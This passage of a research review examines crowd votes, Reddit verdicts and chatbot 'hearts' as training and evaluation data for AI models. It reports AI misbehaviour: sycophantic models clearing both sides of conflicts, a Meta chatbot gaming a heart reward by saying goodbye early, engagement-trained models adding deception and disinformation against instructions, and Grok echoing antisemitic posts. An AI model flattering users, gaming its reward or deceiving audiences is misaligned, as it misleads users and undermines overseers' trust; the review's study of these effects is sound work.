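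Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype meant to predict how people would judge a situation, not to give moral advice. They defended learning from ordinary judgments by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethical principles could be worked out from the considered judgments of competent people. They agreed that a model trained this way also learns people's prejudices, and that designers would need to add explicit principles to correct them. They also argued that AI systems already act in situations with moral stakes, so leaving them without any understanding of moral norms would be dangerous.

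The reply addresses the objection only if users read Delphi's answers as predictions, and a bare "it's wrong" doesn't encourage that. It also implies a testable factual claim. A prediction of how people would judge has to be about some group of people, so if the evidence comes from r/AmItheAsshole, we first need to know who does the judging there.

### Who the judges are

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, searched 456,200 posts for writers who gave their sex and age, often in a form like "F29". They used both a pattern search and a language model, and kept a user only when the two agreed. This left 105,376 people, 72,921 women and 32,455 men. Their median year of birth was 1998, and half were born between 1994 and 2002.

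Of the people who stated both, 69% were women, whereas Pew's 2026 figures imply that about 53% of Reddit's American users are men. Figures for the whole site would therefore have misrepresented this forum, and they may also misrepresent other subreddits that supply preference data.

The 69% figure is uncertain because it covers only users who chose to disclose their age and sex. These 105,376 users were about 4% of the 2.4 million accounts in the data, and all of them had posted a story of their own, since that is where people state these details. Another 1.7 million accounts had only ever commented, so the age and sex of most of the people who act as judges are unknown. Women may also be more willing than men to post, or to state their sex when they do. *Morality in The Mundane* found that 90% of the posters whose sex it could identify were women, but it used different search rules and included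 only posts that had drawn high-scoring comments from established members.

Hou and colleagues found that users who disclosed their details were only slightly more active than other users who both posted and commented. This is mildly reassuring, but equally active people can hold different moral views. The data also end in 2022, so they describe the people whose judgments are in Scruples better than the forum's current members.

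Hou and colleagues then studied 126,716 comments for which they knew the sex and age of both the commenter and the poster. Women wrote 81% of them. After controlling for both people's sex and age, and for the post's topic, length and score, the researchers found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to give a favourable verdict to a poster of their own sex. Similarity in age had a smaller effect. The chance of a favourable verdict rose by about one percentage point when the ratio between the two people's ages narrowed by a factor of 1.5, for instance from 20 and 30 to 20 and 20. This effect was weaker among older commenters.

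The sex effect came from conflicts between a man and a woman, where commenters were 5.43 points more likely to clear a poster of their own sex. Commenters seem to side with the person of their own sex, which would explain why there was no reliable effect when the poster and the opponent were the same sex.

Because 81% of the commenters are female, this effect slightly favours women. If the 5.43-point effect is equally strong for male and female commenters, it raises the share of favourable comments by 0.81 × 5.43 = 4.4 points for a woman in conflict with a man, and by 0.19 × 5.43 = 1.0 point for a man in conflict with a woman. This 3.4-point difference can change the result on a closely divided post, but on few others.

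Earlier studies had found a larger disadvantage for men. Botzer and colleagues found that self-described men were more likely to be judged at fault, and other researchers found the same for men and for older posters. But men and women may post about different conflicts, or behave differently in them. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales designed a study to separate the effect of a poster's declared gender from the effect of the situation, and concluded that gender did not bias the verdicts (*Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, 2024). A small average bias like the one implied by Hou and colleagues' results could still be hard to detect, especially if male and female commenters are biased in opposite directions.

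None of these studies can show whether the commenters share the moral views of people outside the forum.

### Which conflicts the forum judges

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, sorted 369,161 posts from the subreddit into 29 types, and a post could belong to several. The most common type, with 44% of posts, was about the writer doing something that a partner, relative or friend disapproved of. Commenters were harshest about cheating. On the average post about it, 45% of judgments went against the person who had cheated. They were most lenient about failing to do what someone close had wanted or expected, with an average of 24% of judgments against the person who had failed to do it.

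Readers who believe that adult children owe their parents a great deal might be surprised by the forum's leniency toward people who refuse their relatives' demands. The forum is in English, and the users whose age is known are mostly young, so other communities could see family demands differently. A model trained on these verdicts would learn that refusing a relative is usually fine, with few examples from communities that disagree.

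The posts also leave out much of morality. People ask the forum about things they feel unsure of, so few posts describe extreme wrongs. Yudkin and colleagues add that the forum's question may lead users to judge a person's character instead of the act.

### Whether other people agree with the forum

Yudkin and colleagues made the closest comparison with the American public. They asked 510 people, chosen to match the census, to describe a time they worried they were in the wrong. A separate group judged how wrong each writer had been, and the researchers sorted the stories into the same 29 types.

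The types that were common on Reddit were also common in the stories, with a correlation of 0.73. The types that Reddit's users condemned most also tended to draw the harshest judgments from the other group, with a correlation of 0.68. This is good evidence that people outside the forum broadly share its ranking of misdeeds.

The correlation is weaker evidence about individual verdicts. The two groups judged different stories, and a correlation ignores differences in overall severity. If Reddit's users had blamed people 20 percentage points less often for every type of conduct, the correlation would be the same. The census-matched group also supplied the stories, and other people judged them. The result therefore can't show how often a cross-section of Americans would disagree with one of the forum's verdicts.

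Chen and colleagues had outsiders judge the forum's posts. They recruited 2,159 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each two conflicts drawn at random from a set of 135. Participants decided whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit's commenters agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group labelled the conflict's topic instead. Everyone then judged the conflict again.

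In the control group, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgments, compared with 15.9% among participants who saw how divided Reddit was. The rate was 27.3% for those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. The information also made some participants more confident. Where confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9% of judgments, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

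Most judgments still stayed the same. But these participants saw only a percentage, while Reddit commenters can see other people's arguments and which comments are popular. The number of commenters who agree on a post therefore probably overstates how many would have reached that verdict alone.

The counts in Chen and colleagues' appendix can also be used to calculate how often outsiders agreed with Reddit before they saw how it had divided. In the two groups that were later shown this division, 1,241 of 2,156 first verdicts (58%) matched the side most commenters had taken, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

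Across the 135 conflicts, an average of 34% of Reddit commenters took the minority side, so a commenter chosen at random would have matched the majority 66% of the time. The outsiders matched it about 58% of the time. With more than 2,000 judgments, that eight-point gap is too large to be chance.

Several things limit how far this result applies. Chen and colleagues chose 105 of the 135 conflicts because 30% to 50% of commenters had taken the minority side, so agreement on ordinary posts is probably higher. They drew the posts from an archive that ends in April 2020 and excluded topics such as race, sex and death. Of their participants, 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom, so the sample did not represent any one public. Commenters may also have been swayed by each other's verdicts, and some of the eight points would then reflect herding rather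 than a difference in moral views. Even so, on contested questions the forum's majority is a poor guide to what an individual outside it will think.

### The crowd as the standard in tests for flattery

Researchers have recently shifted from training models on these verdicts to testing models with them. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues used them to test for *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave models posts whose writers forum users had judged to be at fault, and counted an answer as sycophantic if the model told the writer they had done nothing wrong.

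Reddit's verdicts are useful in some ways for testing whether a model flatters users. People who ask whether they were in the wrong usually hope to hear that they weren't, and Reddit commenters have already judged some of them to be at fault. But the test counts it as flattery when a model clears a poster whom Reddit blamed, even though the model may disagree with the verdict or be lenient with everyone.

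Chen and colleagues' participants had no reason to flatter anyone, yet 42% of their first verdicts on divided conflicts differed from Reddit's majority. If the rate is similar for posters whom Reddit blamed, a test built from such posts would classify about two fifths of these people's answers as sycophantic. Choosing posts on which nearly all commenters agreed would reduce the problem, as would reporting how often ordinary people judge the same posters not at fault, as a baseline for the model's score.

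Cheng and colleagues also ran a test that depends much less on the crowd's judgment. They gave models the same conflict from each side in turn, and in 48% of cases the models told each person they were not in the wrong. That can be a fair answer, and the forum has a label for conflicts in which nobody is at fault, but commenters use it in only about 7% of judgments. A model that clears both people in nearly half of the conflicts is very likely responding to who is asking.

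In a 2025 study, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked seven language models to assign blame in more than 10,000 of the forum's conflicts, without assuming that either the models or the Redditors were right. The models' judgments differed substantially from the Redditors'. Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but the models agreed little with one another. Differences in how much each model flatters users could explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it, so a model's distance from the forum's verdict is a poor measure of flattery by itself.

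A model's agreement with the forum is also hard to interpret. Public archives have held the posts and comments for years, so a model's training data may include both a conflict and its verdict. The model could then repeat the verdict without evaluating the conflict.

Researchers could replace the forum's verdicts with independent ones at a modest price. Chen and colleagues paid each participant £1.95 for a session that included two conflicts and several questionnaires. At that rate, 20 independent judgments on each of 2,000 posts would cost about £39,000 before the recruitment site's fees. Researchers could also choose the judges and record their age, sex and country.

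## What a model learns from skewed data

The flaws in forum votes matter for AI only if they persist through training. Fitting a reward model to the votes could weaken or strengthen the voters' peculiarities, and so could using that reward model to steer another model.

### Six models steered by Reddit scores

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, built a reward model from Reddit data. They took about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, leaving out explicit material and anything not in English. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment above it. A reply to a comment with 1,000 points therefore needed 400, and a reply to one with 10 points needed 4, which stops the largest forums from supplying all the rewarding comments. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters to predict the label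 from the post, the comment above and the neighbouring replies. They removed the forum's name, the author and the time of posting from the input. The model labelled 71% of unseen comments correctly.

Next they used it to steer six language models (two Falcon, one Llama and three Pythia) with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once on ordinary chat prompts, so that Reddit influenced it only through the scores, and once on Reddit conversations, which also exposed it to Reddit's own language.

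The researchers expected karma to teach a model to "read the room", and humour was one test of this. All six models improved on a humour benchmark in both runs, but the gains were tiny. The best result was 0.535, up from 0.512. The benchmark contains equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes, so if the scores are accuracies, guessing would earn 0.5. Five of the six models were better at recognising whether a text is positive or negative after training on ordinary chats than after training on Reddit text. The exception was Falcon 1B.

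The table shows toxicity, where lower is better, and truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Toxicity before | After ordinary chats | After Reddit text | Truthfulness before | After ordinary chats | After Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
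| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Toxicity fell in five of the six models when they were trained on ordinary chats. When they were trained on Reddit text, it rose in the Falcon and Llama models and fell in the Pythia models. So rewarding a model for what Reddit voters like did not by itself make it more toxic, and the Reddit text did more harm than the votes.

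According to the paper's abstract, factuality drops "across all conditions". The paper's figures show that all six models became less truthful in the runs on ordinary chats, but all three Pythia models improved in the runs on Reddit text.

However, the improvement looks suspicious. The two smaller Pythia models finished at −5.435 and −5.436, although they started almost six points apart and one is more than ten times the size of the other. They are unlikely to have become equally truthful. They may instead have collapsed into the same kind of output, such as very short or repetitive text, that happens to score well on this measure. That would also explain why their toxicity fell so far, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

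Scott and Roberts used a general knowledge test to check whether training had made the models forget things. Scores fell by at most three points, so they concluded that forgetting was not the cause. That reasoning works for Falcon 7B, which started at 65%. But the Pythia models started between 20% and 25%, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question, so they had no measurable knowledge to lose.

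The models trained on ordinary chats were given no Reddit text, so their loss of truthfulness must have come through the reinforcement learning. Scott and Roberts blame the reward signal, and write that being rewarding across communities typically means giving up strict factuality. This is plausible, since readers often upvote a confident answer without checking it. But the experiment doesn't include a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices for comparison. Annotators may like confident answers too, in which case the loss comes from rewarding approval in general and has little to do with Reddit.

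### Stereotypes and flattery

The test for stereotyping gives a model pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Scott and Roberts count a lower score as better, and by that standard all six models improved on ordinary chats and all but Pythia 6.9B improved on Reddit text. But if zero means that a model assigns both sentences equal probability, five of the six were already below it, leaning against the stereotype. On that reading, Pythia 70M became more biased when its score fell from −0.19 to −2.07.

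The average also hides differences between types of stereotype. Training on ordinary chats reduced socioeconomic bias much more than training on Reddit text did, but it didn't reduce racial bias. The researchers infer that the socioeconomic bias came mostly from the Reddit text and the racial bias from the reward model. If so, a chatbot trained on Reddit's votes would still pick up the racial bias, even if it were never trained on Reddit's text.

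Training on Reddit text did not consistently make models more sycophantic, although the site's voting might be expected to reward flattery. The benchmark measures how far a model echoes the views a user has stated. Falcon 1B's score fell from 0.48 to 0.38 after training on ordinary chats and to 0.18 after training on Reddit text, and Falcon 7B behaved similarly. Llama's score rose slightly and the Pythia models' scores stayed near zero, so the overall effect was not statistically reliable. One reason may be that a comment's score comes mostly from onlookers, who may be annoyed by a reply that tells the poster what he wants to hear.

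The six models are small, and Llama's results are also doubtful because the reward model was itself a Llama, which may have made it easier for a larger Llama to exploit. A more important limit, which Scott and Roberts acknowledge, is that they didn't test political bias. By the 2026 usage rates, American Democrats are 60% more likely than Republicans to use Reddit, so politics is the first place to look for the voters' skew. The experiment shows that karma changes a model's manner and accuracy, but it leaves open whose opinions the model picks up.

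### Why the better predictor gave worse results

In a second version of the experiment, Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the name of the forum and the date and time of posting. Its predictions of which comments would do well improved by about 3% to 4%. They then used this reward model to steer two of the models, Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B, on ordinary chats.

Falcon 1B got worse. Its toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, where the reward model without the extra information had lowered it to 0.041. Sycophancy rose from 0.48 to 0.59 instead of falling to 0.38, and its humour score dropped below where it had started. The results for Pythia 1B were mixed. Humour and stereotyping came out worse than with the simpler reward model, while toxicity and sycophancy came out lower. (The toxicity figure, −0.018, is negative, which is odd for a quantity that is positive everywhere else in the paper.)

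The researchers explain this as *shortcut learning*, in which a model makes good predictions from features that have little to do with what it was supposed to learn. Suppose that nearly any quick joke earns high karma on one forum, while most replies on another earn little. A reward model given the forum and the hour of posting can estimate a comment's karma without using its text. These features improve its predictions because they do affect karma. The hour matters because early comments get seen more, which is why the Stanford researchers imposed their time rule.

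A reward model that can predict much of its Reddit training data from the subreddit and time of posting learns less about the wording of replies. Private conversations with a chatbot have neither cue, so there the model has to rely on what it learned about wording. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the highest-scoring replies, including those that score highly by accident.

This evidence is thin because it comes from two small models, but it is a clear example of a problem with choosing reward models by how well they predict held-out votes. A comment's popularity depends partly on the circumstances around it, and developers want a chatbot to learn only the other factors.

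### Measuring whose opinions a model matches

The usual method for identifying whose views end up in a model comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of American adults, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They could then compare these probabilities with the spread of answers among all respondents, or among any of 60 groups such as Democrats or people over 65.

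Most survey answers have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the comparison has to treat a near miss as better than a wide one. The measure is the one that Vendeville and colleagues used for French X users, subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means a closer match. For a question with N options,

match = 1 − (average steps moved / (N − 1))

and the final score is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means identical spreads.

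If the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across a question's four ordered options, a model that always gives the first answer agrees with the largest group. Turning the public's distribution into the model's means moving 30% of people one step, 20% two steps and 10% three, an average of one step. The largest possible average is three steps, so the match is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For a model that gives each option 25% of the time, the average move is half a step and the match is 0.83, so a model that has learned nothing about public opinion scores higher than one that has learned the most common answer.

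This arithmetic helps to explain what Santurkar and colleagues found. They tested nine models. Some were base models, trained only to predict internet text, and others were trained further on human feedback. All nine were less like the American public than any of the 60 groups was. On most topics, the gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Developers use feedback training to bring models closer to what people want, but it made OpenAI's models match the public less well.

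The base models most resembled lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models most resembled liberal, well-educated, high-income and non-religious people.

Text-davinci-003, the most heavily trained of the nine models, matched both liberals and very conservative people less closely than OpenAI's base model davinci did, but the drop was smaller for liberals. The match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, and the match with very conservative people fell from 0.772 to 0.661. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. More than 99% of its answers approved of Joe Biden, a level of agreement that no large group of Democrats reaches. Santurkar and colleagues describe it as almost a caricature of the groups it resembled. A reward model that gives each answer a single score, the same for everyone, makes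 this kind of collapse likely, because training rewards the highest-scoring answer every time, even when a minority of people prefer another.

The lean wasn't uniform, as even text-davinci-003 gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. The study covers only American opinion and multiple-choice answers, and all nine models are now several generations old.

### What the reward models favour

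Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method one step earlier in the process, to seven publicly available reward models, most of them tested in 2024. A reward model doesn't write answers, so Elle attached each survey option to its question and recorded the model's score. Elle then converted the scores to percentages with the exponential formula from the Bradley-Terry model, extended to more than two options.

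How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on which model it was. In a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models tended to match the same groups well, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between their orderings of the groups. Agreement was strongest across income groups (0.91), high for party (0.83) and age (0.80), and weak for ethnicity (0.30). The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 well, but matched people at the political extremes and some religious groups poorly. Telling a model which group to imitate made almost no difference.

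These aren't the groups that dominate Reddit, or the ones that OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled. The way the match is calculated may explain the result. If a reward model gives four short survey options nearly the same score, its percentages will be nearly equal, and it will best match whichever group is most divided. In the example above, a group that splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% would have a match of 0.95 with a model that scores all four options equally, against 0.83 for the public. People with firm ideologies or strong religious commitments tend to agree with each other, so they would match least. That is roughly the order Elle found. This doesn't prove that the result is an artefact, but it would be rash to treat it as evidence that reward models have absorbed the opinions of the American South.

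*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world talked to chatbots, rated the answers and described themselves in a questionnaire. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether a reward model ranked them in the same order as the person had. This test is much closer to a reward model's training than any survey question is, because it also involves comparing answers.

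An audit of nine reward models found that the gap in agreement between the best-served and worst-served groups was largest for religion, at 8 to 16 percentage points, compared with 3 to 8 for location and 4 to 8 for ethnicity. Gender made less difference in most of the models. The religion figures probably overstate the problem, because the gap between the highest and lowest groups grows when some groups are tiny, and PRISM has few followers of some religions. The gaps by location and ethnicity were statistically solid in nearly all nine models.

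Two of the reward models were built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, but trained on different preference data. One had larger gaps than the other by religion (14.9 points versus 9.9) and location (8.1 versus 5.1), but a smaller gap by marital status (2.2 versus 5.1). So the choice of preference data seems to affect which people a reward model serves badly, although the two developers may also have trained their models differently in other ways.

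### How much of the skew comes from social media

OpenAI's base models learned from web pages that Reddit votes had helped to select, but the models' opinions came closest to those of moderates on low incomes. Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more Democratic than other Americans, so the models should have resembled educated liberals if they had learned the voters' opinions from those pages.

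The models that did resemble Reddit's users got their lean from another source. Paid annotators provided the feedback used to train OpenAI's early instruction-following models, and Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups those models matched are consistent with what OpenAI had published about the annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. They caution that information about the annotators for the commercial versions is not public, so the resemblance can't show who they were. Blaming Reddit when a chatbot leans towards young graduates is therefore a guess, and this limited evidence counts against it.

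For some groups, the cause of a poor match can't be isolated, because they are scarce among both annotators and Reddit users and either shortage would produce the same result. All nine models in the 2023 study matched people over 65 badly. Almost none of the annotators OpenAI reported on were over 65, and only 6% of Americans that age use Reddit even now.

The changes in KARMA are easier to trace because the experimenters added the Reddit signal themselves. The loss of truthfulness and the uncorrected racial bias appeared in models exposed to Reddit only through its votes. But KARMA includes no comparison with another reward model, so it is uncertain how much of this is specific to Reddit.

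### Do neutral choices carry other opinions with them?

Much of the vote data is about everyday topics such as raspberries and spreadsheets. Although this data contains no opinions on immigration or religion, it may not be harmless, because the voters hold such opinions and their preferences among everyday answers could faintly reflect them.

A 2025 result is one reason to take the possibility seriously. Alex Cloud and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, although the numbers never referred to animals. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Human voters are therefore a poor analogy, because they share no parameters with the model trained on their votes.

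Two researchers at Stanford then studied the same question using preferences from people. From PRISM they took only conversations in which nobody had asked the participants to discuss values or controversial subjects, and collected about 600 preference pairs each from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used the pairs to train four copies of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, through *direct preference optimisation*, which needs no separate reward model. They compared each copy's answers on international opinion surveys with the answers of people in the four countries.

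The copies did not move closer to opinion in their own countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion, at about 0.74 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and further from Chilean and Mexican opinion, at 0.70 to 0.72.

The study also reports an "own-country advantage", which is how much better a copy matched its own country than it matched the other three on average. It was about +0.02 for the American and British copies, −0.03 for the Chilean and −0.02 for the Mexican, and none of these differed reliably from zero. Four identical models would have produced the same pattern. If a model has a match of 0.74 for the two English-speaking countries and 0.71 for the two Latin American ones, its American "advantage" is 0.74 minus the average of 0.74, 0.71 and 0.71, which is 0.02. Its Chilean "advantage" is −0.02. So the measure picked up the base model's existing lean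 toward the English-speaking countries.

The two copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but a program for telling their writing apart was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A test with six hundred pairs and a tiny model could easily miss a real effect, so this is weak evidence that neutral choices are safe. It does suggest that opinions learned from neutral choices are a minor worry compared with those learned from votes on contested questions. Forum datasets such as Stanford's also contain plenty of these votes, and a reward model can learn voters' opinions directly from them.

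### Training on what is popular

Likes and shares can also influence training without preference pairs, when they are used to select the text a model trains on. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested how training on popular posts affects a model. The researchers made two small collections from a million public tweets written between 2021 and 2023. One contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The other contained tweets of more than 100 tokens that nobody had reacted to. They trained four small models further on one collection or the other, then gave all of them the same brief instruction tuning.

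Before training on any tweets, Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 77.2 on a test of school science questions that ask for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 72.1 after training on the long, unpopular tweets and 57.2 after training on the short, popular ones. It also got worse at finding information in long documents and complied with more harmful requests. Most of its mistakes on the science questions came from skipping the reasoning. After it trained on the popular tweets, 84% of its wrong answers showed no reasoning.

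A model trained on short tweets might well learn to be brief, regardless of who liked them. The researchers therefore ran two comparisons, one varying only tweet length and the other only popularity.

| Difference between the two collections | Reasoning | Long documents | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short against long | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popular against ignored | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
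| Short and popular against long and ignored | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity harmed reasoning more than shortness did, and by itself it did slightly more harm than the two together. Shortness accounted for most of the harm to safety. According to the abstract, popularity is the better indicator of the effect, but this is true only for the reasoning test, not the other two.

The damage was also hard to undo. Training on the tweets had lowered the model's reasoning score by 20 points. After the researchers retrained it on ten times as many instructions, which contained almost five times as much text as the tweets, it still scored 17 points below the original.

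On a personality test, the model's psychopathy score rose from 2 to 76 after training on popular tweets, but it also rose to 40 after training on ignored ones, so about half the change came from training on tweets of any kind. Popularity is a bad sign on platforms where short, provocative posts are popular, but these findings concern viral tweets and may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI's Reddit filter for GPT-2 set a far lower bar for popularity and selected linked web pages instead of short posts, and Wang and colleagues found that votes on Stack Exchange improved reward models.

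In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models that competed in simulations to sell products, win votes or attract engagement on social media. Training reinforced whatever won over the audience. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The largest increase in disinformation was on social media, where it rose by 188.6%, to nearly three times its previous level, while engagement rose by 7.5%. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

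The audiences were simulated, so real users may reward lies at a different rate. But the result shows that if invented details make a post even slightly more engaging, a model trained for long enough will learn to use them everywhere. The same thing may have happened in KARMA, where karma gave accuracy no special weight and accuracy fell.

### Hearts on a chatbot's messages

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried this with real people in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Like the defenders of forum votes, they prefer users' own reactions to the judgments of annotators who follow researchers' guidelines. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot about a week later.

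Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The researchers built a dataset of a million messages, 10% of them with hearts, so that the reward model had enough examples. They trained this model to estimate the chance that a message would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, all using reward models for helpfulness and safety. One version ignored the hearts, one gave them a small weight and one gave them a larger weight. Meta tested each version on its users with at least a million prompts.

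The reward model predicted hearts well. Over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later observed. The training also increased hearts, by 28% for the version with the larger weight.

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, from a base of one in a thousand, but the chatbot's average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The version with the small weight got 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which understates the loss of helpfulness. The main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

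Some of the change came from gaming the reward. People tend to give a heart when a conversation ends well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to users who hadn't finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The bias against safe answers has a similar origin. When a chatbot rightly refuses a request, the user rarely sends a heart, so the reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues used a safety classifier to filter such examples out of the data, but this hardly helped. Perhaps that is because nearly every refusal in the data lacks a heart, including the appropriate ones, and deleting the worst cases leaves that pattern in place. The team kept the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

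This is a clear case of selection bias. One message in a thousand carries a signal, and the people who send it are mostly in a good mood, near the end of a pleasant chat. Forum votes are less extreme because onlookers vote too and people can downvote. But the Stanford pairs exclude comments that members voted down, and they also contain few examples of correct answers that were unwelcome.

### When a chatbot repeats the posts it is reading

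On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update rather than training on data from X's users. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said outdated code in the update had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI also said, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

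ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* quotes two instructions from the outdated code, one telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and another telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A chatbot that has to answer a thread in the manner of the people in it will sound like them, so in a thread full of antisemites it will predictably sound antisemitic.

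The distinction between context and training matters for judging user data. A model's *context* is the text available to it when it answers: the instructions, the conversation, and any posts it has looked up. Training changes the model's parameters. A post in the context stops affecting the model once it is removed, while training affects every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with X. Xing and colleagues' models continued to reason badly with no tweets in their context. xAI said the problem with Grok stopped once the company removed the code.

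Other odd behaviour at the time also came from context. Techdirt's sharply critical *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes AI researcher Simon Willison's discovery that Grok looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. A chatbot that does this will closely echo Musk's views even if it was not trained on his likes.

xAI's account doesn't clear the training altogether. How far a model goes along with hateful posts and a provocative instruction depends on what its training taught it to resist. Musk's own explanation, which PolitiFact quotes, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", and that sounds more like a trained disposition than a fault in some code upstream. Outsiders could have separated the two by giving the same instructions and the same threads to Grok and to other models, and then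 giving Grok the questions without the threads. Nor did the problem end with the outdated code. In March 2026, as StartupCafe's *Platforma X (Twitter) investighează postări rasiste şi ofensatoare* reports from Sky News, X was investigating racist posts that Grok had written at users' request.

Behavior that a model picks up from its context can also end up in training data. Grok's replies are public posts on X, where people like and share them, and X's terms allow AI training on what its users post. If a reply imitated an extremist thread and got likes from the thread's readers, it would look like something people wanted to read in a dataset of popular posts.

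## Why more data does not cure a skewed sample, and what weighting can do

A defender of user data can accept that Reddit's voters, or the people who put hearts on a chatbot's messages, differ from the public, and still see this as an ordinary statistical problem. Pollsters routinely deal with skewed samples. They can collect more answers or use *weighting*, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on known traits.

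Collecting more answers does not by itself make a skewed sample representative. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, describe how the American magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to a postal survey before the 1936 presidential election and predicted a landslide for the Republican, Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Most of the people who replied owned a car or a telephone or subscribed to the magazine, and few were among Roosevelt's core supporters. George Gallup and two other pollsters came reasonably close to the actual result with much smaller but more representative samples.

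### What determines the size of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average in a dataset and the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, which measures how much people differ. If everyone prefers the same response, σ is zero and one person's answer is enough. For a choice between two responses, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly.

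The middle term depends on f, the fraction of the population in the data. It is zero when the data include everyone, 1 when they include half the population, and about 10 when they include 1%. The number of answers matters only through this fraction.

The first term, ρ (rho), is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a person is in the data and their answer. If people who prefer response A are just as likely to end up in the data as people who prefer B, ρ is zero. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to take part. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, however it was collected, provided that the recorded answers are what people really think.

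Meng applied it to the 2016 presidential election. A large online survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. Suppose the country is evenly divided and 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answer polls. A ρ of −0.005 then means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump would get 47.5% in the poll, 2.5 points too low.

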